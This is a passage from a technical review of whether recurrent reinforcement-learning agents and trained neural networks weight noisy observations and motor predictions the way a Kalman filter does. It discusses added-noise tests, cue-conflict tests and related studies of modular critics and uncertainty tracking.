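The agent still took less efficient paths and had a lower reward rate than the modular agent, which had to learn its estimate from scratch. A good estimate therefore doesn't guarantee good control. The EKF gave the actor an estimate of its position, but the actor still had to learn from the critic what to do there. For example, a critic that can't distinguish positions just inside the reward zone from those just outside will undervalue stopping near the edge. An actor trained by that critic will go further in before stopping, even if its position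 estimate is accurate.

Good estimates still helped. After extended training, the holistic EKF agent steered better than the fully holistic agent in harder versions of the task, though not as well as the modular one. Poor steering in a trained agent is therefore not in itself evidence of a poor estimate.

### More modules or more specialised ones?

The modular critic differs from the holistic critic in several ways at once. It has more modules and more layers, its memory is separate, and the current action takes a different route. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these differences with three more critics of similar size:

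| Modules in the critic | Where the current action enters | What the design confines to one module |
|---|---|---|
| One LSTM (holistic) | The LSTM | Nothing |
| Two LSTMs | Both | Nothing |
| LSTM, then MLP | Both | The estimate |
| Two LSTMs | Only the later LSTM | The value |
| LSTM, then MLP (modular) | Only the MLP | The estimate and the value |

They combined these five critics with three actors (one LSTM, two LSTMs, or an LSTM and an MLP) and gave all the agents extended training. Agents with the modular critic had the highest reward rate on the original task and also did best on harder versions of it. Across the agents, TD error and reward rate had a correlation of −0.93.

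The most informative comparison is between the two critics made of an LSTM and an MLP. They have the same parts, depth and division of memory, and differ only in whether the LSTM receives the current action. The critic whose LSTM received it did worse, and was no better than the holistic critic, which has only one module. So neither the extra module nor the extra layers can explain the modular critic's advantage. Of the two critics made of a pair of LSTMs, the one that kept the action out of the earlier LSTM also did better.

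Confining the estimate to one module had a less consistent effect, helping only when the design also confined the value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specialisation matters, not the number of modules. More narrowly, the results show that it matters where the current action enters the critic. The entry point could matter because it makes the modules specialise. It could also matter because the actor learns from how Q changes with the action, and that signal may be cleaner when the action bypasses the critic's memory.

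### Does the split fit the task?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the structure of the task. Updating the belief takes memory, but the value depends only on the belief and the current action. The modular critic has these dependencies built in, while the holistic critic has to learn them, so it should need more data. The results fit this explanation, since holistic agents did learn weights that matched the noise when given ten times as much training. But their control remained worse, so the architecture affected more than the speed of learning.

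These dependencies extend beyond steering, however, because the belief is a sufficient statistic in every POMDP. If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, the same split should help in many other partially observable tasks, but they tested only one task, which isn't enough to establish that.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it would help everywhere. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is better than the others when averaged over all possible tasks, and describe two tasks that favour the holistic agent. In one, the flow readings are much noisier than in training, and the holistic agent did better because it had learned to rely more on its commands. The other gives a larger reward for stopping nearer the centre of the zone and doesn't discount for time. They expect the holistic agent to do better there too, since it already tends to stop closer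 to the centre.

These examples show that the holistic agent's habits happen to suit some other tasks, but not that the holistic design would learn those tasks better. If both designs trained from scratch with rewards for stopping at the centre, the modular agent might well outperform the holistic one again. A better test of the explanation would be a task that needs a lot of memory and little further calculation, where 128 LSTM units might be too few and 220 enough.

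### Do separate modules specialise?

Recent studies suggest that dividing a network into modules is often not enough to make them specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, each of which received an image of a different digit. The network had to output one of the digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd or both even. Each module could have recognised its own digit and passed on a single bit. Yet the modules specialised only weakly, even with about nine-tenths of the possible connections between them missing. Strong specialisation required extremely sparse connections or very small modules, as well as digits that varied independently. Giving the modules separate inputs also helped.

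By that standard, the link between Zhang and colleagues' modules is far from sparse, since every unit in the MLP's first layer receives input from all 128 LSTM units. But Béna and Goodman's modules were alike, and either could in principle take over the other's job. Zhang and colleagues' modules are limited more strictly than a shortage of connections would limit them, because the MLP has no memory and the LSTM can't calculate the value of the current action, which it never receives.

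Training can also encourage modules to specialise. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided layers of an image classifier into groups of neurons that competed for each image. Only the most active group passed on its output, and an extra term in the training objective encouraged the network to use all the groups. Images from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues' networks have no such competition, so any specialisation must come from the limits on memory and inputs.

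*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares agents whose actor and critic share most of a network with agents that keep them separate. When the networks were separate, the actor's specialised in information about actions, while the critic's kept more about values and how one situation leads to the next. An agent with separate networks also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. All of Zhang and colleagues' agents have separate actors and critics, so the separation can't explain the differences between them. But Garcin and colleagues also found that the critic influences which experiences the actor collects. A modular critic might therefore improve an actor's estimate partly by leading it to collect more useful training data, although the study did not test algorithms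 like TD3, which learn from stored experience.

Earlier work had improved game-playing agents by replacing one layer with several "expert" modules. In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) found that a single, larger expert did about as well. Most of the benefit came from an accompanying change, which preserved the spatial layout of image features instead of flattening them into one long list. An improvement that seems to come from modules may therefore have another cause. Zhang and colleagues compared matched critics, which rules out many such causes, but the comparison doesn't measure what each module does. Béna and Goodman tested their modules by reading out information from each one and by disabling one at a time. The same tests on the modular critic could show whether its LSTM leaves the calculation of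 value to the MLP.

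## Testing the weighting by adding noise

An agent that relies heavily on its flow readings should steer badly when those readings become noisier, and should be much less affected when its joystick becomes erratic. An agent that relies on its commands should show the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained agents this way because success in the ordinary task reveals little about which source an agent relies on.

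How lopsided the damage should be follows from the error in the agent's estimate of its own speed. If the agent gives the flow a fixed weight K and the command a weight of 1 − K, the error variance is

(1 − K)²σa² + K²σo²

With K = 0.8, the error variance is 0.04σa² + 0.64σo², so adding variance to the flow observation increases the error variance 16 times as much as adding the same variance to the prediction from the command. Under the default noise, the error has a standard deviation of 18 cm/s. Raising the observation noise by 80 cm/s, from 20 to 100, increases this to 80 cm/s. Raising the prediction noise by the same amount, from 40 to 120, increases it to only 29 cm/s. With K = 0.2 and the two starting noise levels swapped, the error rises to 29 cm/s with the added observation noise and 80 cm/s with the added prediction noise.

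The argument only works if K stays the same while the noise changes. A network's parameters are fixed after training, but its hidden state could in principle reflect that something is wrong and shift the weighting within a trial. That is unlikely to help much in this task, because the inputs don't show which source has become noisier.

### Scoring the stops

The test needs an accuracy measure that is sensitive to small errors. The fraction of rewarded trials is a poor measure because an agent can be 50 cm off and still get its reward. Zhang and colleagues instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a measure from signal detection theory, and build the curve from the agent's stops.

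For every radius from zero upwards, they count the fraction of trials that would have earned a reward if the zone had that radius. Then they shuffle the targets across trials, so that each stop is paired with another trial's target, and count again. Plotting the true fraction against the shuffled fraction at each radius gives the curve. If the stops have nothing to do with the targets, the two fractions are equal and the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5. If the agent always stops exactly on target, the AUC is close to 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen stop is closer to its own target than another randomly chosen stop is to a shuffled one.

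The AUC depends on where in the zone an agent aims and on how well it estimates its position. An agent that always stopped exactly 60 cm short of the centre would earn every reward but have an AUC of only about 0.9 (calculated from the distribution of targets). The holistic agent had a slightly higher AUC than the modular agent on the ordinary task, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the modular agent's habit of stopping near the edge to save time.

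The noise test therefore compares each agent with itself. The AUC drop is the agent's AUC under the training noise minus its AUC under a higher noise level. The targets cover about 9 m², so the chance that a shuffled target lies within a distance d of a given stop is roughly πd² divided by that area. As long as errors are small, the AUC then falls in proportion to the mean squared stopping error. A constant shortfall adds the same amount to that error at every noise level, so it largely cancels out of the AUC drop.

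### Two yardsticks and 25 conditions

To learn how reliance on each source affects this measure, Zhang and colleagues built two agents with known weights. Both use an EKF in place of recurrent networks and learned to steer from its estimates. One trained with the default noise, 0.2G for prediction and 0.1G for observation, which gives K = 0.8. The other trained with the two levels swapped, which gives K = 0.2. After training, they froze these gains so neither filter could adjust its weighting to the extra noise. They call the first agent "over observer" and the second "over predictor"; here they are the observation-reliant EKF and the prediction-reliant EKF.

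Zhang and colleagues added 0, 0.2G, 0.4G, 0.6G or 0.8G to each agent's training levels of prediction noise and observation noise, in all 25 combinations. For an agent with the default training, prediction noise ranged from 40 to 200 cm/s and observation noise from 20 to 180 cm/s, with turning noise scaled up to match. They ran 2,000 trials for each of the eight seeds and averaged the results to get a five-by-five table of AUC drops for each agent.

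As expected, the observation-reliant EKF lost more accuracy from extra observation noise, and the prediction-reliant EKF lost more from extra prediction noise. For each agent with recurrent networks, Zhang and colleagues then correlated the 25 entries in its table with those in each EKF table.

Of the four combinations of holistic and modular networks, the fully modular agent came closest to the observation-reliant EKF. This was the right weighting, because the flow was the better source when all four agents were trained. Agents with holistic critics more closely resembled the prediction-reliant EKF, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they gave more weight to the less reliable source. This is a little surprising, because all the agents began training with noiseless flow readings.

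Holistic agents learned to rely more on the flow, as they should, when trained with double the prediction noise (0.4G). At this noise level, the flow is 16 times as reliable as the command, and the best weight for the flow rises to 0.94. Training for ten times as long at the default noise also moved the agents towards the flow. The holistic design therefore slowed their learning to rely on the flow but didn't prevent it.

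### What a correlation can distinguish

A high correlation with the K = 0.8 table is evidence that the agent's own K is about 0.8 only if agents with K further from 0.8 would correlate less well. The table below gives a rough check, using the error variance in place of the AUC because the AUC drop follows the squared error while errors are small. For agents with the default training and various fixed weights, it gives the correlation across the 25 conditions with each of the two EKF agents. Zhang and colleagues do not report these correlations, which are calculated from the published noise levels.

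| Agent's weight on the flow | Correlation with observation-reliant EKF | Correlation with prediction-reliant EKF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores its commands) | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 0 (ignores the flow) | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Any weight on the speedometer from 0.7 to 1 gives nearly the same correlation. An agent that ignored its commands altogether would score 0.997, which couldn't be distinguished from a perfect match in an experiment of this size. A single table therefore can't separate Kalman-like weighting from the simplest alternative, using the speedometer alone.

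This is because the weights are squared in the variance. At K = 0.8 the command contributes only 0.04σa² to the error variance, so removing it barely changes the pattern. Correlation also ignores overall size. Added observation noise raises the error variance about 1.6 times as much for an agent with K = 1 as for one with K = 0.8, but multiplying every entry in a table by 1.6 doesn't change its correlations.

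The row for K = 0.5 shows that an agent that gave its two sources equal weight would look more like the prediction-reliant EKF (0.81) than the observation-reliant one (0.70). The resemblance switches to the observation-reliant EKF at a weight of about 0.52. So the results are good evidence that agents with holistic critics gave the flow too little weight, but they don't establish that the weight was less than half. The holistic agent's advantage when the flow is far noisier than the command fits K = 0.5 as well as it fits K = 0.2.

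These figures are rough, since the variance only approximates the AUC. At the highest observation noise, an agent with K = 0.8 that drives two seconds to the farthest targets would misjudge its position by well over a metre. Errors that large bring the AUC closer to 0.5, where it can't fall much further, so it would differ less among the worst cases in the table. A network might also respond differently to extreme readings. A filter with a fixed gain responds in proportion to the reading, but an LSTM's internal signals saturate, so a reading of 500 cm/s, far beyond anything in training, may not have two and a half times the effect of a reading of 200 cm/s.

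The same test would be more informative with a finer set of EKF agents for comparison, with gains of 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1. Comparing the size of the drops as well as their pattern would then narrow the range of weights that could have produced a given agent's table.

### Changing the noise in training

Better evidence comes from training the same kind of agent under different noise. An agent that ignores its commands should keep ignoring them when they become the better source. Zhang and colleagues trained a modular agent with the two noise levels swapped, and its table came to resemble that of the prediction-reliant EKF. Only the noise differed, not the architecture or the training schedule, so a built-in preference for the flow can't explain both results.

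They then extended this to a full grid, setting prediction noise and observation noise each to 0, 0.1G, 0.2G or 0.3G. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained a modular and a holistic agent, with eight seeds apiece. They tested each agent in its own 25 conditions, for nearly 13 million trials in total. The best weight on the flow in each training condition is as follows.

| Prediction noise | Observation noise 0 | 0.1G | 0.2G | 0.3G |
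|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1G | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2G | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.3G | 1 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

(Without any noise, the two sources always agree, so every weight gives the same perfect estimate and training has no reason to prefer one.)

The modular agents relied more on whichever source, the flow or their commands, was more reliable under the noise in training. Without the longer training, the holistic agents were less consistent, and they seemed to rely on their commands in some conditions where the flow was more reliable.

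The design could have distorted the comparison, because each agent's test noise starts from its own training level. Agents with different training therefore face different test conditions, and two agents that weight the sources identically can get different correlations. Adding 0.2G to a source that is already noisy raises its variance by more than adding 0.2G to a clean one, so the source that was noisier in training dominates the table and the agent seems to rely on it. This distortion is fortunate because it works against the pattern expected of an extended Kalman filter, which relies less on a noisier source.

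An agent that always weights its sources equally, whatever the noise, would appear to lean towards the less reliable one. If it trained with prediction noise of 0.3G and observation noise of 0.1G, its table would correlate at 0.64 with the observation-reliant EKF and at 0.85 with the prediction-reliant one (again using the variance in place of the AUC). Swapping the training noise levels would swap the two correlations. The modular agents leaned towards the more reliable source, so their result is stronger than it looks. The holistic agents appeared to prefer the less reliable source, but agents that had learned roughly equal weights and never adjusted them could have produced the same result, so the evidence for that preference is weaker than it seems.

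The grid still doesn't show how finely the modular agents tuned their weights, because an agent that used only whichever source was better in training could score slightly higher than one that weighted both sources correctly. For example, with prediction noise of 0.3G and observation noise of 0.2G, the best weight on the flow is 0.69. An agent with that weight would correlate at 0.988 with the observation-reliant EKF, while an agent that used only the flow and discarded its commands would correlate at 0.997.

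The conditions with equal noise should best show whether an agent combines the two sources or uses only one. If an agent uses the correct weight of 0.5, its table should correlate at about 0.76 with both EKF tables. If it uses a single source, the correlation should be close to 1 with one EKF table and close to 0 with the other. Each seed would have to be checked separately, because if half of the agents used only the flow and half used only the commands, their average would look like equal weighting even though no agent weighted the sources equally.

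### Noise that moves the agent

Prediction noise moves the agent as well as making its predictions less accurate. At the highest test level, the noise in a single time step pushes the agent 20 cm off its intended course and turns it by 9° (one standard deviation each). Even an agent that knew its exact position would find it harder to stop in the right place. Some of the drop in performance is therefore unrelated to the agent's weighting, and an agent that handles these disturbances poorly will look as if it relies on its commands.

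The EKF agents get pushed around too, so comparing tables removes part of this effect. But each EKF agent learned to steer with its own critics, and the agents steer differently. The "holistic EKF" agent, which steers inefficiently despite having a filter, would be a useful control. Running it through the 25 conditions with its gain frozen would show how much poor steering alone can change a table.

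Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, faced the same difficulty with an agent that drives a wheeled robot through buildings. They wanted to know whether the agent predicts its own movement and then corrects the prediction from its sensors. It has a camera, depth sensors, odometry (which measures how far the wheels have turned) and an estimate of its position. It trained in a simulator that reproduced how the robot accelerates and brakes, and learned mostly from reward, with an additional training signal for predicting where the goal was relative to itself. On the real robot, it reached its goal in 92.5% of trials.

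Like Zhang and colleagues, Janny and colleagues degraded each side and measured the loss. They added errors to the odometry, and they changed the simulated robot's response time, damping or top speed so that the agent's expectations about its own movement would be wrong. These changes have different units, so they needed a common scale. They ran 1,000 five-second sequences of actions in both the original and the altered simulator and measured the distance between the robot's two positions along the way. A change in damping and an odometry error that both produce a gap of half a metre then count as equally severe.

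On this scale, the agent's success rate fell most steeply with errors in odometry, but changes in response time and damping reduced it almost as much. Janny and colleagues interpret this as prediction and correction "akin to a Kalman filter". The result is good evidence that both the sensors and the expected dynamics matter to the agent, but it provides little evidence of how the agent weights them. A robot that brakes late is harder to stop even if its position estimate is exact, and Janny and colleagues note that such changes could lower success by creating unfamiliar conditions or making the task harder. The changes were also systematic errors in the agent's model, whereas a Kalman gain depends on random noise.

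A second analysis in the same paper replaced one input at a time and calculated how much each contributed to success. Odometry and the depth sensors contributed a lot, but the previous action (the efference copy) contributed much less. The network could still rely on prediction, which needs the last command, because the robot's policy chooses each action from its hidden state. The network may therefore already contain most of the information in the efference copy. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' actors, which choose their actions deterministically once training is over. Scrambling the efference copy is therefore a poor way to measure how much an agent relies on prediction, and changing the observation is safer.

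### Measuring the gain itself

Both studies infer the weights from how badly the agents perform, but performance also depends on many other things. A more direct method is to measure the estimate and the innovation at each step and calculate what fraction of the innovation is added to the estimate.

Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, measured this for small recurrent networks that watched a sequence of zeros and ones and predicted the next item. The probability of a one jumped to a new value now and then, without warning. Here the network's estimate is simply its output p, so the gain at each step is the change in the estimate divided by the prediction error:

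(p(t+1) − p(t)) / (x(t+1) − p(t))

where x(t+1) is the new item. They call it the effective learning rate, and it is well defined whatever algorithm the network uses. If the estimate is 0.4, a one arrives and the estimate rises to 0.52, the gain is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. Foucault and Meyniel could then lay the network's gain alongside that of the ideal observer, step by step. In networks with gates, the two peaked at the same times after a jump and at almost the same height. A correlation between tables of performance could not have shown that the heights agreed.

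The steering agents don't output an estimate of where they are, so an experimenter has to read it from the actor's hidden state with a linear decoder, a regression that predicts the agent's position from the activity of its units. The innovation for forward speed is easy to calculate, since it is the flow reading minus the speed that the last command should have produced. For an agent driving straight ahead, the regression is then

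change in decoded distance = β₁ × (200·a_v)·Δt + β₂ × (o_v − 200·a_v)·Δt + error

An EKF with the default noise gives β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.8. β₂ would be 1 if the agent ignored its commands and 0 if it ignored the flow. The task's ordinary noise produces large enough innovations for the regression, with a standard deviation of 45 cm/s. Even if the decoder's step-to-step errors were as large as 10 cm, 2,000 trials of 20 steps would be enough to estimate β₂ to within a few hundredths. The same regression with heading and turning speed would give the second gain, which the table of AUC drops combines with the first.

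However, the regression could yield a perfect Kalman gain even if the network never calculated one. The decoder is trained on the agent's true position, so it learns whatever combination of units best predicts that position. If the hidden state merely stored the flow readings and the commands, the decoder could combine them itself, and the best combination has a weight of 0.8. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) call this the readout fallacy in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, and they found that recurrent networks trained on a Kalman filtering task did largely recode their inputs. Such storage is possible here too, since 20 steps with two readings and two commands each come to 80 numbers, and the modular actor's LSTM has 128 units.

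The agent's stopping position can be used to test the weighting without a decoder, because it depends only on how the agent's own network combines the flow reading with its prediction. Suppose an experimenter adds 20 cm/s to every forward flow reading without changing how the agent really moves. After two seconds of driving, an agent with K = 0.8 will overestimate how far it has travelled by 32 cm and stop about that much too early. The error would be 40 cm with K = 1 and 8 cm with K = 0.2. If the stops scatter by 30 cm, a thousand trials give their average to within about a centimetre, which is enough to tell these cases apart. An error of 20 cm/s is also no larger than the typical noise in training, so the network would be working under familiar conditions.

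Neither measurement requires training new agents, because Zhang and colleagues have published the trained networks used in their analyses (about 3 GB), the code for the steering task, and the stored results of the noise tests.

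## Whether the weights follow changing reliability

After the first phase of training, one weight on the flow was right for Zhang and colleagues' agents on every trial, so they could settle on it and never change it again. A Kalman filter does more than this when conditions vary, and an estimator can share some of its abilities without having all of them:

- It can have a fixed weight that suits the noise in training, such as 0.8 on the flow.
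- It can change its weight from trial to trial as a source becomes more or less reliable, for example by relying less on the flow when there are few triangles on the screen.
- It can change its gain as its own uncertainty grows or shrinks, even if the sensors stay exactly as they were.

The gain depends partly on the estimator's own uncertainty. Suppose an agent passes a landmark that gives it a reading of its position with an error of 30 cm (one standard deviation). If the agent already knows its position to within 10 cm, the gain on the landmark is 10²/(10² + 30²) = 0.1. If it has travelled a long way and knows its position only to within 60 cm, the gain is 60²/(60² + 30²) = 0.8. So if the reading differs from the agent's estimate by 50 cm, the estimate should move by 5 cm in the first case and 40 cm in the second, although the landmark is equally reliable in both.

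An agent whose weights follow changing reliability must have something in its memory that serves as the variance P. This could be a rough substitute, such as the time since the last landmark. Uncertainty usually grows with that time, so the agent's gain would rise and fall at about the right moments. Many experiments can't distinguish this substitute from an estimate of the variance itself.

### Making two sources disagree

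When two sources agree, the combined estimate is the same whatever their weights. Psychologists therefore measure the weights by making the sources disagree slightly, as Ernst and Banks did with the seen and felt heights of their ridge. If one source indicates 100 cm, the other indicates 110 cm and the observer settles on 108 cm, the weight on the source indicating 110 cm is 0.8. In general, if s₁ and s₂ are the estimates from each source alone and s is the combined estimate, the weight on source 1 is

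w = (s − s₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

This is called a cue-conflict test. It measures the weight w itself, whereas the added-noise test measures the damage that noise does. It also needs only one condition, so an experimenter can repeat it at several levels of reliability to see whether w changes. To test whether w responds to the estimator's own uncertainty, the experimenter keeps the reliability of both sources fixed and introduces the same conflict at times when that uncertainty should be higher or lower.

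The conflict between the two signals has to be small. Ghosh and Butler explain that a disparity in space or time affects whether observers treat the signals as having one source, so a test with a large conflict may measure that judgement instead of the weights. A large conflict may also give a network inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Unequal weights from equal cues

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, ran this test on small neural networks. A network had to estimate a quantity from two groups of 50 simulated neurons. Each neuron had a preferred value and fired most when the true value was close to it, but the number of spikes was random. On each trial, a strength g multiplied the average firing of a whole group, and a larger g made the group's signal more reliable. Orhan and Ma call g a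 gain, but it isn't a Kalman gain.

In the simplest case, the best estimate is found by taking the preferred value of the neuron that fired each spike and averaging these values over all spikes from both groups. If one group fires 30 spikes centred on 10 and the other fires 10 spikes centred on 14, the average is 11, so the first group gets a weight of 0.75. The stronger group counts for more because it fires more, so no variance has to be calculated. Ernst and Banks had suggested that the brain might get its weights in a similar way.

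The networks received only the true value as feedback after each trial, and they never received the strengths or any information about probabilities. In some runs, Orhan and Ma trained the networks on all 25 combinations of five strengths for each group. In others, they trained them on only two combinations, one with both groups at their weakest and one with both at their strongest, and then tested them on all 25.

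For the cue-conflict test, the strengths of the two groups ranged from 5 to 25. The network was trained on 50 examples in which the groups always had equal strength and encoded the same value, so a weight of 0.5 would have worked well on all of them. When Orhan and Ma made the groups disagree, the network still shifted its weight correctly towards the stronger group as the ratio of strengths varied from 1:5 to 5:1. Over that range, the best weight on the first group rises from 0.17 to 0.83.

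Orhan and Ma attribute this partly to the fact that the best estimate doesn't change if both groups become stronger together, so some of the untrained combinations are equivalent to trained ones. For the rest, they credit the network's architecture, which happens to favour the correct generalization. Chance differences in firing may also have helped, because even at equal strength, one group usually fires a few more spikes than the other, and the best estimate then gives that group slightly more weight.

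The conflict trials are better evidence than the network's accuracy. Across the 25 combinations, the network's error was 10.9% above the optimum. By the inverse-variance rule, an estimator that always weighted the groups equally would be only about 9% above the optimum, because the groups' reliabilities are not very different in most of the combinations. At a ratio of 5:1, it would be 34% above. Accuracy was more informative in the main experiments, where firing was 20 times weaker. Orhan and Ma compared those networks with a baseline that read each cue optimally but weighted the two equally. That baseline did much worse than the optimum, while the trained networks came close to it.

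With spike counts, a network could follow reliability just by adding up its input, which might have made the problem too easy. Orhan and Ma therefore also tried inputs in which a less reliable signal lowered the peak of the firing and raised the background, leaving the average firing the same. The networks still performed nearly optimally. This performance depended on training the connections into the hidden layer. When Orhan and Ma left those connections at random values and trained only the output, the error in cue combination was more than twice the optimum.

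The steering agents have a harder problem because they learn from reward instead of from the right answer, and because a single flow reading, such as 180 cm/s, doesn't show how reliable it is. An agent could learn about reliability only from how the readings behave over time. A 2025 study by Anil and colleagues found that recurrent networks can use such patterns. In its task, as Ghosh and Butler describe it, a predator has to work out where its prey is heading from sparse bursts of signals. Networks without memory did reasonably well when their estimates from every moment were added up, but recurrent networks did significantly better because they could detect the bursts.

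### A signal that keeps moving

Orhan and Ma also trained recurrent networks to follow a moving signal, which calls for a Kalman filter. At each of 25 steps, the signal kept 90% of its previous value and gained random noise with a variance of 1. The network received one group of spikes per step, with a strength drawn at random between 0.3 and 3. If V is the variance after the last correction and R is the error variance of the new reading, then

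P = 0.81·V + 1  and  K = P/(P + R)

R changes at every step with the strength, and V depends on how reliable the earlier readings were. So the gain has to adjust to both the reliability of the current reading and the estimator's own uncertainty. The networks came close to the optimum, even when they had trained only on strengths of 0.3 and 3.

A network needs to store its uncertainty to make a perfect estimate in this task, but it could do almost as well without it. Orhan and Ma make the stronger claim that an accurate estimate requires it. If the error variance of the readings ranges from 0.5 to 5, P is 1.3 after a long run of the best readings and 2.3 after a long run of the worst. The right gain for a reading with a variance of 2 is 0.39 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. A filter that responded to the reliability of each reading but always assumed the same middling P would have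 an error within about 2% of the Kalman filter's. Near-optimal accuracy is therefore good evidence that the networks followed the reliability of each reading, but weak evidence that they followed their own uncertainty.

Orhan and Ma also tested more directly whether a network stores uncertainty. They took a network trained to combine two cues, froze its hidden layer, and connected that layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. Only the rest of the larger network could learn. Weighting the third cue correctly required information about the combined reliability of the first two, which was available only from the frozen layer. The larger network performed close to the optimum, so the frozen layer must have kept most of the information about reliability.

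They repeated this with a layer from a network that had learned to add an object's position relative to the eye to the eye's position. The best answer doesn't depend on how reliable the two inputs are, but the layer still carried information about their reliability. In networks of this kind, a more reliable input activated fewer hidden units, but activated them more strongly.

But the original networks may not have used this information. The network that added positions did not need it, and any layer that preserves most of its input would also do well on the same test. A network that tracks its own uncertainty must both store that uncertainty and use it to adjust the gain.

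### Finding a position from occasional walls

Landmarks make stored uncertainty more useful. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (Kanitscheider and Fiete, 2016) describes a task in which a simulated rat runs around an enclosure with ten corners. The rat starts each trial without knowing its position. It receives noisy readings of its speed and direction, and it learns something about its position only when it touches a wall. Each touch gives the rat's distance and angle relative to the wall, but many places along the walls produce the same reading.

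Kanitscheider and Fiete trained an LSTM network with 256 units on 5,000 trials, using the true position as feedback. They compared it with three other estimators that received the same readings:

- a particle filter with 1,000 samples, which knew the shape of the enclosure;
- a single-hypothesis filter, which also knew the shape but kept only one estimated position and corrected it at each touch;
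- path integration alone, which ignored the walls.

The network's error fell sharply over about the first five touches and ended as low as the particle filter's. The single-hypothesis filter's error fell at first, then grew steadily. The error in path integration grew without limit.

This shows that the network did more than keep one position and correct it, but its advantage may not have come from using the right gain. The rat's possible positions often formed a curved band or several separate clusters. A filter with a single estimate handles these shapes badly whatever its gain, and so would an EKF, which assumes one Gaussian peak. The network is therefore closer to a full Bayesian filter than to an EKF. It would be informative to also compare the network with a filter that keeps several candidate positions but always corrects them by the same fraction.

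Kanitscheider and Fiete also tested whether the network represents its uncertainty. A linear regression on the hidden units could predict how widely the particle filter's samples were spread in each direction and how the two directions were correlated, as one would expect if it does. However, the spread depends largely on where the rat last touched a wall and how long ago, so a network that stored only those facts might allow a similar prediction.

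The same method worked in harder versions of the task. When the rat was in one of 100 familiar enclosures and had to work out which one, a network with 256 units did about as well as a particle filter with 10,000 samples. In enclosures new to the network, its error was about 50% higher than that of a particle filter that had the map.

Foucault and Meyniel measured the gain at each step and found that it rose and fell with the ideal observer's, which is clearer evidence on the gain itself. But their networks, like the rat's network and Orhan and Ma's, learned from correct answers.

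### Agents trained on reward

*Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2025 paper by Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues, describes recurrent agents that learned from reward in a task where the correct gain changes greatly. A hidden helicopter drops bags, and the agent slides a bucket along a line of 300 units to catch them. Bags land around the helicopter's position with a standard deviation of 20 units. In the change-point condition, the helicopter jumps to a random position on about one trial in eight. In the oddball condition, it drifts slowly, but one bag in eight lands somewhere random.

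A plain Kalman filter's gain depends only on variances, so the filter would correct its estimate by the same fraction of the prediction error whether that error was small or large. In this task, the best gain depends on the size of the error. The table gives the best gain for bags that land at different distances from the prediction, calculated from the published settings and assuming the agent knows the helicopter's position to within 10 units.

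| Distance from prediction | Change-point condition | Oddball condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 80 units | 0.95 | 0.01 |

In one condition, a bag that lands 80 units away almost certainly means that the helicopter has jumped, while in the other it almost certainly means that the bag is a fluke.

Kumar and colleagues calculated each agent's gain as the movement of its bucket divided by its last error. For an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.95, the gain rose with the size of the error in the change-point condition and fell in the oddball condition, as it should. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.5 moved too little after change-points and too much after oddballs. When they trained 50 agents at each of several discount factors, agents with values from 0.7 to 0.95 behaved nearly optimally.

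Reward training can therefore produce a gain that changes from trial to trial while the network's parameters stay fixed. However, the agents had considerable help. One input indicated which condition they were in, another gave their last error, and they could see the helicopter for the first half of training. Kumar and colleagues have not yet fitted Bayesian models to the agents' behaviour, so it isn't known how close the gains came to the best values.

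The bucket's movement may also differ from the change in the agent's estimate. The bucket moves 10 units per step, and each step delays the reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving 80 units takes eight steps and reduces the value of the next catch to 1/256 of what it would otherwise be. An agent with an exact estimate of the helicopter's new position might still stop the bucket well short of it. This could explain why such agents moved too little after jumps, but not why they moved toward flukes.

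Drifting bandit tasks allow a different kind of test, because the agent's choices can reveal its uncertainty. The agent repeatedly picks one of four slot machines whose average payoffs drift. It sees only the payoff of the machine it picked, so it should become less certain about the others the longer it goes without picking them. A Kalman filter for this task increases the variance of its payoff estimate for a machine while that machine goes unpicked, then applies a higher gain to the machine's next payoff.

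In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) trained 180 LSTM agents on such a task, 30 at each of six sizes from 48 to 576 units. Each agent learned from 50,000 games of 300 choices. The researchers then fitted two models to the agents' choices. Both models used a Kalman filter to estimate the payoffs and allowed for a habit of repeating earlier choices, but only one gave a bonus to machines with uncertain payoffs.

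For agents with 64 to 192 units, the model fitted more than half of the games better without the bonus. For agents with 576 units, including the bonus improved the fit substantially. The bonus averaged 0.80 in these agents and 1.48 in 31 human players, though the evidence for a difference between the two groups was inconclusive. Larger networks therefore behaved more as if they tracked their uncertainty and acted on it.

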